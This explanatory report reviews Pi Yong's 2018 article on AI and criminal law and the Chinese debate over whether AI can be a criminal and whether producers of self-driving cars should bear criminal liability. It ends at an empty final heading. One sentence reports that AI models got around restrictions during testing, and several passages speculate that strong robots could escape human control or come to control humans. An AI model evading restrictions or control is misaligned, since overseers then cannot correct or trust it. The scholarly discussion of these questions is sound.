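# Pi Yong's 2018 article on artificial intelligence and criminal law, and its reception

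## The article and the Chinese debate it joined

"Basic Issues of Criminal Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence" (人工智能刑事法治的基本问题) is an article by Pi Yong (皮勇), a Chinese professor of criminal law. It appeared in the fifth issue of 比较法研究, a Chinese journal of comparative law, in 2018, when many criminal lawyers in China were starting to write about artificial intelligence (AI). Later works cite it for the positions that AI carries serious safety risks, that the law must not treat an AI system as a criminal, and that criminal law should require the people who build and run AI to control its risks.

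### The text and its author

A search found neither the article's full text nor an abstract, so the only evidence of its contents is two later works that cite it by page.

Pi wrote one of them, *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任* (2022), titled in English "On the Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer's Criminal Liability" and published in the same journal. In it, Pi cites pages 157–159 of the 2018 article for the view that people develop AI in order to use it and would never let it form a will beyond human control, let alone grant it legal status and then punish its "crimes". Pi also cites pages 164–165 in support of a proposed offence for producers who refuse to manage the safety of self-driving cars already on the road.

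Yu Chong, of the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the other source, *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路* (2019), which discusses company compliance programmes as a way of preventing AI crime. It cites page 156 of Pi's article for what else legal scholars were discussing: liability in tort, the social status of AI, and how to respond as algorithms change. It cites page 158 for the claim that controlling the risks of AI requires safety control over the whole process of research, supply and use, and that criminal law is an indispensable part of that control.

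Four footnotes are limited evidence for reconstructing an article of at least ten pages, and Pi wrote two of them in retrospect, after more than three years of further work. The 2022 article also discusses much that the footnotes do not trace to 2018, such as how a car's software should choose in an emergency and what can fairly be asked of the person in the driver's seat. Those arguments should be dated to 2022 unless evidence of an earlier date is found.

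Pi came to law from engineering. The staff page at Tongji University in Shanghai lists a first degree in communications and electronic engineering from Wuhan University (1995), a master's in radio electronics from Sun Yat-sen University (1998), and a doctorate in criminal law from Wuhan (2001). Pi stayed at Wuhan from July 2001 to December 2020, and was there when the 2018 article was published. During those years Pi also held a postdoctoral post at Renmin University and spent a year as a visiting scholar at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg. By 2022 Pi was a professor at Tongji's Shanghai International College of Intellectual Property.

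The research since then has stayed close to the 2018 theme. *On the Criminal Law Issues of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Pi, 2021) took the same position on hospital systems, arguing that they cannot fully replace physicians and that the law cannot recognise them as independent subjects of medical crimes. The 2022 article acknowledges two state-funded projects, one on protecting network security through criminal law and one on criminal-law safeguards for the safe development of AI.

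### Why criminal lawyers turned to AI

In July 2017 the State Council, China's central government, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Authors on opposite sides of the later debate quote different parts of it.

Liu Xianquan, a professor at the East China University of Political Science and Law and the best-known defender of the idea that robots could one day be criminals, emphasizes the promise of AI. In an essay on how criminal responsibility is changing in the age of AI, translated into Japanese as *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*, Liu points out that the plan made AI a matter of national strategy. Liu adds that in October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China's chance to seize a new technological and industrial revolution depended on faster progress in AI. Pi instead quotes the plan's warnings. The State Council wanted the country to "attach great importance"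 to possible safety risks while it pushed AI forward, and to keep the technology safe, reliable and controllable. It also asked for safety rules for self-driving cars soon, so that the technology could come into use quickly on a legal footing, and a criminal lawyer could read this as a request to work on the subject.

Articles on AI and criminal law quickly followed. In 2019 Yu mapped the competing positions, and every Chinese article cited in that passage, including Pi's, dated from 2018. According to Ye Liangfang of Zhejiang University in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a fit subject of criminal responsibility?"), researchers in one discipline after another were adding AI to their work, and criminal lawyers did not want to be left behind.

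It is hard to say how much of this the plan caused. Ye attributes the general revival of AI research to big data, deep learning and neural networks, which would have attracted lawyers' attention without any government document. Crashes involving Tesla cars had also given lawyers concrete cases to argue about.

Some colleagues thought the boom was unhealthy. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, Liu Yanhong (2019) criticized an "anti-intellectual" turn in legal research on AI. Liu agreed that the field was flourishing as never before, but complained that much of the work combined "AI" and "law" at random and raised false problems. Liu argued that AI had only raised the question of how to apply familiar knowledge in new settings, and had not challenged the basic doctrines of law at all.

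Many of the problems that critics called false concern strong AI, which does not exist. In this debate, strong AI means a system with its own consciousness and will, while weak AI carries out tasks without them. Liu Xianquan arranges the two as a timeline, with ordinary robots as yesterday, weak AI as today and strong AI as tomorrow. The distinction does not depend on how capable a system is. *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成*, an article on whether systems such as ChatGPT could come to bear criminal responsibility, calls the arrival of such systems revolutionary but still classes them as weak AI. A machine could presumably outperform every human expert and still count as weak AI if nobody credited it with a will. This makes the boundary hard to settle by experiment. The distinction matters because, as Ye observes, the case for treating AI as a criminal presupposes that strong AI will arrive.

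### The law behind the dispute

Under Chinese criminal law, only natural persons and organisations such as companies can be criminal subjects, meaning that they can commit a crime and answer for it. A natural person must also have capacity for criminal responsibility, the ability to recognise and control what one is doing. Because the law holds organisations responsible even though they have no body or mind, some of the writers Yu surveys propose treating AI as a special subject between a human being and an organisation. Yu replies that criminal law is for punishing people, and that only natural persons have capacity for responsibility.

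In *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径*, Wu Yisen (2025) distinguishes the criminal subject from the acting subject, an entity whose conduct criminal law can assess even if it cannot be held responsible or punished. Wu thinks existing Chinese law leaves room to count some AI systems as acting subjects.

The criminal liability of the humans involved depends almost entirely on the difference between intent and negligence. A person acts with intent if they know that an act will have a harmful result and either want that result or let it happen. A person is negligent if they should have foreseen the harm but carelessly failed to, or if they foresaw it but trusted too easily that it would not happen. A company that ships a car knowing that its software fails the applicable standard is therefore in a different legal position from one that never tested for a fault it should have thought of. The second company may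 have committed no crime, since Chinese law punishes negligence only where a provision makes it a crime. Pi calls the punishment of negligence an exception, and infers that laws and regulations must clearly define the duties on which it rests.

Those duties are called the duty of care, which is the duty to foresee and avoid harm. Pi explains that a person who breaches the duty can be convicted only if they were able to meet it. AI strains this part of the law more than any other, because a system that keeps learning after its sale may do things its maker could not have predicted in any detail. By July 2026, courts and textbooks had not settled how specific the maker's foresight must be. That month, Zhou Guangquan (2026) proposed a middle standard in *人工智能时代的过失犯论*, an article on negligence in the age of AI. Zhou holds that the maker need not foresee the accident in much detail, but that a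 mere feeling of unease is not enough.

Two further ideas support leniency. The first is permitted risk, a danger that society accepts for the sake of a useful activity. The law does not blame people who carry out the activity for harm that results from it. Road traffic is the standard example. Everyone knows that it will kill people, but nobody prosecutes carmakers just for knowing this.

The other idea, the restraint of criminal law (谦抑), applies to the law as a whole and means that the state should punish only where milder means, such as damages or insurance, are not enough. Lawyers often express this by calling criminal law the last line of defence, but people who use the phrase need not favour waiting. Wei Chao (2024) uses it in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*, an article on who is to blame when self-driving cars crash, and concludes that criminal law must prepare in advance. At the time, Chinese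 ministries were naming nine consortia to pilot highly automated cars on public roads, and driverless ride services were already running in Wuhan, Chongqing, Beijing and Shenzhen.

Two existing offences come up again and again, and most of the practical argument is about whether either of them fits.

Causing a traffic accident (交通肇事罪) is a crime of negligence. It requires a breach of traffic regulations that directly endangers road safety, and under a Supreme People's Court interpretation of November 2000 it applies only where public traffic rules are in force. A fatal crash on a closed test track falls under other offences, such as negligently causing death. The typical offender is a driver. Pi maintains that a company that only makes the car does not drive it and so cannot commit this crime. *论智能辅助场景下交通事故的刑事责任*, a study of accidents involving driver-assistance systems, reaches the same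 conclusion about manufacturers, but holds that they could still be charged with negligently causing serious injury or death.

The second offence, producing or selling products that fail safety standards (生产、销售不符合安全标准的产品罪), does apply to manufacturers. But it requires intent, and there must be a standard that the product fails. China's Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or to other people's property. A product that falls short of a national or industry health and safety standard is also defective. In *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任*, an article on makers of defective AI products, Huang Chenchen (2020) found that no system of safety standards for AI products had yet taken shape. Two years later Pi reported the same gap for fully self-driving cars. Pi added that better standards would not fully solve the problem, because a standard applies to the car as it leaves the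 factory, and a system that learns in use will change after that.

If a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, a prosecutor could make little use of either offence, assuming Pi is right about the first and the standards for the second are missing. Pang and Olkhovik see a smaller gap in the law. Their comparison of Russia and China, *Criminal liability for actions of artificial intelligence*, sorts AI crimes into three types by how well existing law covers them, and counts some as fully covered.

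### Where the authors divide

Pi's 2022 article treats whether criminal law should apply to self-driving accidents at all as a basic question. Pi disagrees with those who would leave such accidents to compensation and compulsory insurance because they favor restraint in using criminal law and fear stifling a young industry.

The question of whether an AI system can itself be a criminal drew most of the early attention. Ye notes that criminal lawyers, unlike researchers in other disciplines, concentrated on this question, and in particular on harmful acts that a system might carry out on its own, outside anything its designers had programmed.

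Anyone who rejects criminal status for machines still has to decide which humans are criminally responsible for the harm, or accept that nobody will stand trial for some deaths. Pi lists the owner, the user, the passenger, the designer of the algorithm and the producer as candidates.

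## Whether the risks of AI call for criminal law

Before deciding whom to punish, a criminal lawyer has to show that AI is dangerous enough to justify punishing anyone. Pi begins with the benefits. In the abstract of an article on medical AI, Pi says that such systems improve diagnosis and treatment and lower medical risk, then turns to their inherent limits. Pi's 2022 article on cars also starts with the benefits, citing research that attributes 90% of crashes to human failings such as inattention and fatigue, which self-driving cars could reduce or even eliminate. But Pi adds that serious accidents involving Teslas and other cars have destroyed the myth that the technology is safe.

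The 2018 article apparently made the point on a larger scale. In a passage that ends with a footnote to page 158, Yu writes that AI, like nuclear and gene technology, brings both great convenience and major risks. One risk is that a system might develop a will of its own and become superintelligent. Yu is more worried that a few people might use AI to control society, because nobody else could understand or restrain it. Yu wants criminal law to deal with both risks and calls for safety control over the whole process. The footnote directly follows that call, so it is the safest part to credit to Pi. The nuclear comparison could be Yu's own introduction.

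The comparison with nuclear technology supports safety control more directly than it supports punishment. Governments manage nuclear technology mainly through licences, inspections and limits on who may hold the material, backed by criminal penalties. The comparison also suggests a single catastrophe, whereas Pi's later argument rests on road deaths, which would mostly occur one or two at a time.

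Pi expects such deaths even from carefully built cars, because an open road produces more situations than developers can build into a system in advance. Recognition software also needs suitable light and a clear view, and developers cannot train it by putting real children or disabled people in traffic. Pi thinks present science can discover these weaknesses, so a producer could not excuse itself by claiming they were undetectable.

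Another risk is that cars that keep learning after they are sold may pick up bad habits from the traffic around them. Pi's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that "went bad" in conversation with users on its first day. According to Yu, Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours over racist, sexist and Nazi remarks. Carmakers could avoid this risk by switching off learning and updating the software themselves. Pi acknowledges this, but thinks switching off learning would hold back the cars' development.

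### Damages and insurance instead of punishment

Those who want criminal law to hold back think other branches of law can deal with the harm AI will cause. As Pi reports, Si Xiao and Cao Jianfeng argued in 2017 for handling self-driving accidents through damages and compulsory insurance, so that the cars could develop and spread. Wang Junming wrote in 2019 that criminal law should take a rational view of the cars and "should not step in on its own initiative".

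Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend argue that if a society embraces the convenience, opportunities and safety of self-driving cars, it should also accept that robots will sometimes behave unexpectedly and injure random victims, though perhaps very rarely. People can foresee that some of these crashes will happen, but not when they will happen or whom they will injure.

Pi replies that the risk is not low. In Pi's view, accidents are becoming more frequent and more serious, so lawyers have no factual basis for treating deaths as rare exceptions. Pi offers thin evidence for this, citing news reports of individual crashes but giving no accident rate for self-driving cars to compare with the rate for human drivers. The reported crashes also involved Teslas, whose Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. Pi's own definition of a self-driving car excludes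 such systems.

Pi also argues that the public, weighing convenience against life, health and serious loss of property, would not accept harm that everyone can foresee, but offers no survey to support this. Pi's more persuasive argument is that producers get most of the benefit and users get some, while the harm falls mainly on the public. Pi compares a law that excused this to robbing the poor to help the rich. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car did not choose to buy it. But pedestrians benefit too if self-driving cars hit fewer of them than human drivers do, so this argument also depends on accident figures that Pi does not give.

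Pi argues that if a company only has to pay damages, it can treat deaths as a business expense, and a lax safety standard becomes a "licence to kill". Pi's example is the Ford Pinto, a car sold in the 1970s whose rear fuel tank could explode in some collisions, killing or badly injuring people. In Pi's account, Ford knew of the defect, calculated that recalling and altering every car would cost far more than paying for injuries and repairs, and decided against a recall.

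The rest of the Pinto story gives Pi's argument less support. Ford recalled the car in 1978, and in 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide. The case illustrates the temptation, but it does not show that criminal law would remove it. It also concerns a defect that the company knew about. If a fault appears only after a car has been learning on the road for a year, the producer could not have made such a calculation beforehand. Legislators could also set damages too high for a company to absorb, or give a regulator more power to order recalls, before turning to prosecution.

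Pi is closer to the advocates of restraint than the quarrel suggests. Pi argues that milder means fail here because civil and economic pressure will not make producers work hard enough on safety. Pi also wants a public authority to review algorithms before and during use, and warns against expanding producers' liability so far that lawsuits delay the arrival of self-driving cars. Yu likewise thinks that a restrained criminal law, acting only after the event, cannot cope with AI crime. But Yu also thinks that criminal law cannot cope on its own, and so turns to company compliance programmes.

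### False problems and real accidents

All of this assumes that AI has created a new danger. Liu Yanhong doubted this in 2019, partly because lawyers kept mistaking ordinary machines for AI. An automatic machine only repeats a process, whereas Liu held that AI must be able to make its own choices. Liu borrowed a demanding test from the lawyer Gabriel Hallevy, under which an intelligent machine must be able to communicate, know itself, learn about the outside world, pursue goals and create.

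By this standard, the best-known "killer robot", a machine that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, was not AI. Liu Yanhong calls it ordinary equipment that killed the worker because something had set off its automatic routine, and sees no essential difference from other industrial accidents. Treating the death as an AI case would mean treating every tractor injury as one too. Some lawyers had also discussed theft from cash machines as a problem of the AI age, though China has had cash machines since 1987.

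Liu Yanhong is just as scornful about Sophia, a talking robot that received Saudi citizenship in October 2017. People asked whether taking it apart would be murder. Liu Yanhong regards the citizenship as a publicity stunt and the question as a false one. Liu Yanhong also considers it pointless to legislate now for strong AI, comparing this to an ancient emperor making rules about drunk driving. Machines more intelligent than humans would have no reason to accept those laws.

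Liu Yanhong never names Pi in the text or notes, although one note cites another article from the same issue of 比较法研究. Much of the criticism would not apply to Pi anyway. Liu Yanhong objects mainly to rules addressed to machines, and finds new preventive offences easier to understand when they are aimed at human beings, whom they might at least deter. Liu Yanhong also accepts that technology raises a real question about people's duty of care. Pi's proposed offence is aimed at companies, and Pi too asks lawyers to start from scientific facts and not from fantasy. They would still disagree about how soon to punish, since Liu Yanhong complains that criminal lawyers turn to penalties when technical rules for developers and users could serve the same purpose.

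Liu Renwen (劉仁文), another Chinese criminal lawyer, answered Liu Yanhong in a paper at a Sino-Japanese symposium. Waseda University in Tokyo published the paper in its journal 比較法学 as *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属* ("Criminal risks surrounding intelligent agents and the attribution of responsibility for them"). Liu Renwen grants that the critique gave the more radical writers reason to reflect, but calls it a swing from one extreme to the other, because AI has already done harm.

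Liu Renwen's list of examples begins with the death at Volkswagen. In the same year, a Chinese platform used AI to get past CAPTCHAs, the image tests websites use to tell people from programs, and illegally obtained personal data. In 2016, a Tesla crash caused what Liu describes as the first death in a self-driving accident, and in 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Liu admits that such cases are still rare.

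Only the two car crashes on this list answer the critique. Liu Renwen includes the Volkswagen death without addressing the objection that the machine was ordinary automation, and the people behind the CAPTCHA scheme were using AI as a tool. Liu Renwen explains that in the Tesla crash, the system mistook the bright white part of a lorry for the sky. Such an error can kill whether or not the software meets Hallevy's five requirements, so a strict definition of AI does not remove the problem.

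Liu Renwen argues that the principle of restraint exists to keep the state's power to punish within rules, not to make criminal law cover as little as possible. In Liu's view, criminal law may expand where a real danger calls for it. Liu recommends expanding it through security measures rather than punishment. These would let the state remove the danger from a harmful system by technical means without having to blame anyone. Pi appears only in a footnote on who can be a criminal, so neither side of this exchange examined Pi's account of risk.

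### Crimes committed with AI and harm nobody intended

Liu Renwen distinguishes people who abuse AI from systems that escape human control. Writers use "AI crime" to mean different things, so evidence about it is easy to misread without this distinction. Yu explicitly leaves out offences in which AI is only the tool or the target, which are the police's main concern.

Gao Jianxin, Sun Jinping, Cai Yukun and colleagues from the Beijing police (2025) reviewed recent cases from China and abroad in *人工智能犯罪与我国对策研究*, an article on AI crime and how China should respond. They report that AI has appeared in Chinese police cases since 2015, and in more of them each year. In most of the cases they reviewed, people used AI to commit familiar crimes. One gang used voice robots to defraud 1,437 people of more than 35.86 million yuan. In Hong Kong in February 2024, an employee joined a video meeting where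 all the other participants, including several senior managers, were fake, and transferred HK$200 million on their instructions. In August 2023, China's Ministry of Public Security announced that police had solved 79 face-swapping cases and caught 515 suspects.

Some of the article's broader figures are weaker. Gao and colleagues state that deepfake fraud grew by 3,000% in 2023 and AI-written phishing emails by 1,000%, but both numbers come from Qi An Xin, a company that sells security products. They also find that AI could be involved in about a fifth of the categories into which police sort cases, but this doesn't measure how often criminals use it.

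Cases like these have little bearing on the dispute between Pi and the advocates of restraint, because nobody proposes dealing with fraud through insurance instead of criminal law. The law punishes fraud whether the fraudster uses a voice robot or makes the calls in person. Gao and colleagues note with some dissatisfaction that when people spread rumours with AI, the authorities still have to rely on existing provisions, such as those on defamation, fraud and assisting online crime.

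Gao and colleagues recognise two further classes of AI crime. One is deliberate interference with AI systems, for example by poisoning their training data. The other is crime that an AI system commits by itself, beyond its intended functions. This had not yet happened when they wrote, but they did not rule it out and urged scientists and lawyers to study it in advance. Their scheme has no obvious place for accidents. If a car kills someone because its software misreads the road, nobody has used the car for a crime or tampered with it, and it was not acting beyond its intended functions. Pi's 2022 article is about this kind of harm, so even a large count of AI crimes cannot show whether Pi is right.

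AI developers have also reported that models got around restrictions during testing. These reports make it harder to dismiss loss of control as a fantasy, as Liu Yanhong did in 2019, but they do not show that punishment is the right response. The control over research, supply and use that Yu attributes to Pi would cover testing, but the offence that Pi proposed in 2022 would not, because it covers only cars already in use.

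## Whether an AI system can be a criminal

In the first issue of the journal 法学 in 2018, Liu Xianquan and Hu Hejia argued that some robots should bear criminal responsibility. As Ye quotes them, a robot might gain its own consciousness and will through deep learning. It should be held responsible if it then acts outside the limits of its programming and does something seriously harmful that meets the legal definition of a crime. A robot that kills because someone programmed it to is only a weapon, and both sides of the debate would prosecute that person.

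The proposal is attractive because it would fill a gap in criminal responsibility. Liu Renwen, who rejects the proposal, describes the gap well. A conscientious company could build a system that meets every reasonable product standard and still be unable to foresee the particular harm the system later chooses to do. Modern criminal law holds people responsible only for their own blameworthy conduct, so convicting the company's engineers would be unjust, and if the system cannot be tried either, nobody can be tried for the harm.

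### Liu Xianquan's case for yes

In the essay translated into Japanese, Liu Xianquan argues that a strong robot would have the two abilities the law requires of a human offender. It would perceive the facts through "electronic eyes" and "electronic ears" and judge its acts by the ethical and legal rules in its program. Fast computation would let it control those acts precisely. Liu rates a cash machine as 10–30% "human", weak AI as 50–70%, and strong AI as 90% or more. The essay gives no way of measuring these percentages, so they are only illustrative.

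Critics had objected that no penalty in the Chinese code fits a machine, which has no life, liberty or property to lose. Liu Xianquan replies that legislators first decide what is a crime and then find a penalty for it. The 1979 code left out organisations, partly because its main penalties could not apply to them. As organisations committed more crimes, legislators chose fines as the penalty, and the 1997 code made organisations criminal subjects. Liu thinks a strong robot has a better claim to be a criminal subject than a company does, because a company exists only through its members while the robot would have a will of its own.

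Liu Yanhong called such questions false problems, partly because strong AI may never arrive. Liu Xianquan trusts Stephen Hawking's warnings over the reassurances of executives such as Baidu's Robin Li, who have a commercial interest in avoiding regulation. Liu Xianquan also thinks it safer to believe that strong AI is coming. If lawyers prepare and it never comes, they will only have worried needlessly, but if it comes and they haven't prepared, they may be too late.

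Liu Xianquan fears that strong robots might already control humans by the time legislators react. That is a reason to prepare, but not by making robots criminally liable. A penalty passed years earlier would not help much then, since someone would still have to capture the robot and shut it down.

### Penalties for machines

Liu Xianquan proposes three penalties for an AI system without a body. A court could delete the data it needs to commit its crime, which Liu compares to cutting off a murderer's hands. It could modify the program, limiting the system's ability to learn until it can act only under human control. Or it could delete the program, the equivalent of a death sentence. A court could confine a robot with a body while engineers reload its ethical and legal rules, and order it destroyed if this re-education failed. If the law ever let robots own property, courts could fine them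 too.

Pi reports that Lu Youxue and Dou Zezheng argued in 2018 that a self-driving car could itself commit the crime of causing a traffic accident. They too proposed punishing it by deleting its data, modifying its program or permanently destroying it.

Liu Renwen asks whether deleting a robot's "criminal memory" would stop it from offending again and, if changing the program works, why the designers did not write it that way in the first place. Liu also doubts that people could destroy a machine powerful enough to enslave them, the kind supporters of the proposal fear.

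Ye argues that a machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Ye relies on Jeremy Bentham and on the German jurist Feuerbach, who held that punishment deters because people expect it to hurt more than the crime will please them. A machine without feelings cannot fear punishment, and Ye thinks that programming it to imitate emotion would not change that. Zhen Hang (2024), in *人工智能刑法"主体性"否定*, an article against treating AI as a subject of criminal law, also denies that deletion, modification and destruction are penalties. Zhen adds the odd warning that if legislators wrote these measures into the criminal law, the measures might come to apply to humans.

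Liu Xianquan allows that later robots might have feelings. But deleting a program stops it from offending again whether or not it suffers, so Ye's objection does not defeat a penalty meant only to make a robot harmless. However, that purpose does not require treating the robot as a criminal. Under the security measures that Liu Renwen prefers, a court could order the danger removed after hearing technical experts, but it would need evidence that the system had seriously harmed people and would go on doing so. An engineer might carry out the same deletion under either scheme. Liu Xianquan's scheme adds blame, which Liu Renwen thinks makes sense only for someone who can understand the rule they broke.

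### Pi's case for no

Pi argues that people build AI to use it, so they would never let it form a will beyond their control, let alone make it a legal subject and wait for it to commit a crime. The 2022 article traces this argument to the 2018 one. The objection would hold even if machines could suffer. Pi adds that such a system would compete with people for power over society. Pi regards even a fully self-driving car as only a means of transport, like a "well-bred horse" that people have bred for that purpose.

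The horse is a useful comparison because it has a will of its own. It can bolt and kill someone, but nobody would prosecute it, so acting independently cannot be enough to make something a criminal. Unlike a horse, however, the robot in Liu Xianquan's argument would know about the law.

Liu Renwen quotes, without a page number, a passage from the 2018 article in which Pi observes that animals can also discern and control what they do, yet cannot be criminal subjects. Pi concludes that the abilities the law requires must be more than biological and must relate mainly to the norms of human society. A machine that understood those norms might pass this test. The passage still excludes animals and other non-human creations, but the part Liu quotes gives no separate reason for excluding a machine that passes.

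Pi's main argument is therefore about what people should allow. A developer might still break the ban, or produce a machine with a will by accident, and the law would then have to decide what to do with it. Pi's premises suggest disabling the machine as a dangerous object and looking for the humans responsible. If the machine had a mind, though, this would mean destroying it without the hearing that a criminal defendant gets.

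Pi has another argument that would still apply if such a machine were built. Quoting a 2018 article by Ye and Ma Luyao, Pi warns that casually declaring AI a criminal subject would worsen "organised irresponsibility", in which nobody answers for the risks a society produces. For example, a company could blame its product. Liu Xianquan partly guards against this by treating developers and users who act together with a robot as its accomplices, but a developer who merely released the robot might escape liability.

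Pi also considers it illogical for a car to be both the source of a danger and the party responsible for preventing it. This objection is less convincing, because a drunk driver is both. It works only if one already assumes that the car is a thing.

### Could a machine ever have a mind?

In 2019, Ye called for "thorough denial" of the idea that AI is, or ever will be, a fit subject of criminal responsibility. Ye complained that some opponents of the idea stated their view without arguing for it, while others "wavered", rejecting today's machines but conceding that future ones might qualify. Liu Xianquan was talking about strong AI, so objections based on weak AI missed the point.

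Ye does not cite Pi, and the charge of wavering would not fit, because Pi's refusal covers AI with free will and would still apply as the technology improved. But Pi never shows that such AI is impossible, and there would be little point in forbidding it if nobody could build it. Ye would probably say that Pi had accepted the other side's premise without testing it. It is harder to judge whether Pi also argued too briefly, since the 2022 article compresses three pages of the earlier one into a sentence.

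Ye's denial concerns both ability and consciousness. On ability, Ye argued that machines succeeded only in single fields that people had defined for them. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo won through massive data and brute calculation. Ye argued that machines lacked the common sense people acquire from childhood, such as knowing that moving a toy block does not change its colour. They could only copy old knowledge and had no way, even in theory, to discover anything new.

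Liu Xianquan's robot can no longer be dismissed on the ground that machines are good at only one thing. By 2026, a single general-purpose model could work in many fields, and AI systems had found new mathematical proofs.

Progress in AI's abilities has not settled whether a machine can be conscious. Ye considers and rejects three ways of giving a machine consciousness: copying a brain, programming a childlike curiosity, and connecting a brain to a computer. The neuroscientist Christof Koch thought that a computer with the same circuits as a brain would be conscious. Ye replies that the brain is too complex to copy, but this shows only that copying it would be hard. Ye also argues that consciousness develops as a person grows up, and that machines are made of silicon and do not grow up. Even if scientists discovered how consciousness arises, Ye says, they could not put it into a machine. Yet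 Ye admits that scientists know very little about how it arises, so the evidence does not support the conclusion that machines can never be conscious.

Later writers who denied that an AI system can be a criminal defended narrower or less well-supported versions of that position. Feng Wenjie and Li Yongsheng (2020), in *AI刑事责任主体否定论的法理与哲理证成*, agreed with Ye that earlier critics had neglected what their opponents meant by strong AI. But they described even strong AI as an electrically powered machine that humans can control. This assumes away the problem, because the strong robot Liu Xianquan has in mind is no longer under human control.

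Zhen uses a theory that divides cognition into five levels: nerves, mental processes, language, thought and culture. On this account, AI imitates only the lower levels. Zhen also draws on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions correctly by following rules for handling the symbols. Similarly, an AI system might recognise its surroundings without grasping the social meaning of its actions. This is close to Pi's point about human norms. Zhen limits the conclusion to the present and the foreseeable future, which Ye would call wavering.

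In 2019, Liu Xianquan held that only strong robots had a will of their own. In the 2024 article on generative AI, Liu went further, arguing that moral laws as well as natural laws may govern systems such as ChatGPT, as they govern humans. Liu therefore presumes that these systems may have free will, the most essential condition for criminal responsibility. Yet Liu still calls them weak AI, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier scheme, where AI was weak because it lacked an independent will.

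### Rats and companies

Some writers thought that a machine did not need a mind to be a criminal, because the law had already tried other mindless or nonhuman things, including animals. In 1522, a church court in Autun, France, tried rats for eating and destroying the local barley, and a lawyer named Chassenée defended them successfully. According to Ye, the legal scholar William Ewald counted more than two hundred recorded animal trials in western Europe between the ninth and nineteenth centuries. The accused included leeches, dolphins and locusts.

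Ye suggests that medieval people held these trials because they believed that punishing animals worked. People now know that a rat cannot connect its trial with what it did, and that other rats will not learn from its example, so Ye thinks reviving the practice for robots would be a step backwards for reason. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the trials as a precedent, but it does not cover every machine. An AI system that could read the judgment against it would at least differ from a rat, and Ye would have to argue instead that it could not really understand or fear anything.

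Companies are the harder case because Chinese courts already convict them. Ye answers that punishing a company is aimed at the people behind it. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, which gives them a reason to improve how the company is run, and people on its boards make its decisions. When a robot acts on its own, Ye sees no human intention behind the crime that punishment could influence.

Liu Xianquan argues that a robot's independence from people makes it a better candidate for a criminal subject than a company, while Ye argues that this independence means the reason for punishing companies does not apply to robots. Ye's argument is stronger, because Liu's comparison shows only that a criminal subject need not be alive, not that punishment would work on a subject with no people inside it.

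Liu Renwen adds that civil and administrative law recognised companies before criminal law did, but no branch of law has yet recognised AI, so starting with criminal law would violate the principle of restraint. A company can also keep the proceeds of its crimes, but a robot cannot own anything. Legislators could remove both differences by giving robots legal personality and property, and Liu Xianquan already imagines fines for robots that own property.

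### Between a criminal and a tool

Wu has tried to get around this deadlock. According to Wu, those who would make AI a criminal subject cannot say when their theory should begin to apply, while those who call it a tool cannot properly account for its autonomy. If some AI systems counted as acting subjects, a court could assess what the system did as one participant's part in a crime, then hold the people behind it vicariously liable for its act. Wu expects this to make existing doctrines easier to apply, such as those on negligent supervision and on an accomplice who goes further than planned.

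Pi had rejected the starting point of this approach in 2022. Pi argued that an algorithm's control of a car is not conduct under criminal law, and that a person in the driver's seat cannot be guilty of negligently supervising the car, because the car is not a subject. Wu's category would remove that obstacle, but it covers only AI that has autonomous awareness when it acts, so a court would still face the question that Ye and Liu Xianquan could not settle. Vicarious liability is also hard to reconcile with the rule that people answer only for their own blameworthy conduct.

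Wang Chao's *人工智能自主性犯罪的法律应对* (2025), on legal responses to crimes that AI commits autonomously, is closer to Pi's position. Wang sees no realistic basis for recognising AI as a subject and rebuilding the system of penalties around it, and thinks legislators should instead prevent such crimes through civil, administrative and criminal law. Pi had also objected to waiting until a machine offends. But Liu Xianquan also wants safety standards and duties for developers, so choosing prevention does not by itself answer Liu's question about what to do when prevention fails.

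The abstracts of the articles by Wu, Wang, Zhen, and Feng and Li do not mention Pi, so the similarities are not evidence of influence. Liu Renwen cites the 2018 article, but for its point about animals, not its argument about what people should build.

Liu Xianquan and Ye disagree mainly about the facts of machine minds. If scientists proved that a machine had consciousness and a will, Ye's main premise would be false, and Liu Xianquan would favour putting the machine on trial. Pi could still say that nobody should have built it, since Pi and Liu Xianquan disagree about what people should choose to build. Liu Renwen, who differs from Liu Xianquan mainly over what punishment is for, could still say that the state could make the machine safe without a verdict. If scientists instead proved that no machine could ever be conscious, neither Liu Xianquan's proposal nor Pi's ban would apply to anything.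 For the weak AI of 2019, even Liu Xianquan would have prosecuted only developers and users.

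## Which humans should answer for harm done by AI

If an AI system cannot be a criminal, someone else has to answer for the harm it does. Pi chooses the producer, meaning the company that makes an AI product and can still monitor, update or control it after sale. The 2022 article proposes making it a crime for a producer to refuse, in serious circumstances, to perform its safety-management duty. That duty is to monitor a product in use, maintain it and step in when necessary. The footnote to pages 164–165 of the 2018 article supports only the proposed offence, not Pi's list of a carmaker's specific tasks.

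### A duty that continues after the sale

With ordinary cars, the producer is responsible for how the car is made and the driver for how it is used. A fully self-driving car has no driver, so Pi makes the producer responsible for safety at both stages, a principle this report calls whole-process responsibility.

Before the sale, the car must meet its safety standards. After the sale, the producer must keep monitoring the software and keep it closed, so that it cannot change itself without legal review and authorisation. The producer must also study how its cars handle the road, test better procedures and send out updates. If monitoring shows that a car is in serious danger, or someone inside presses an emergency button, the producer must monitor the car remotely or intervene to make it safe.

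Pi gives the remote work to the "dispatcher", a role defined in China's 2021 standard on levels of driving automation, and thinks only the producer can fill that role. But under the standard, a dispatcher activates the system to send cars where they are needed and does not perform driving tasks, so taking control of a car in an emergency would go beyond the role.

Pi wants a public authority to review algorithms, and its decisions would also help a court tell authorised changes to the software from unauthorised ones.

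### A death after the software has changed

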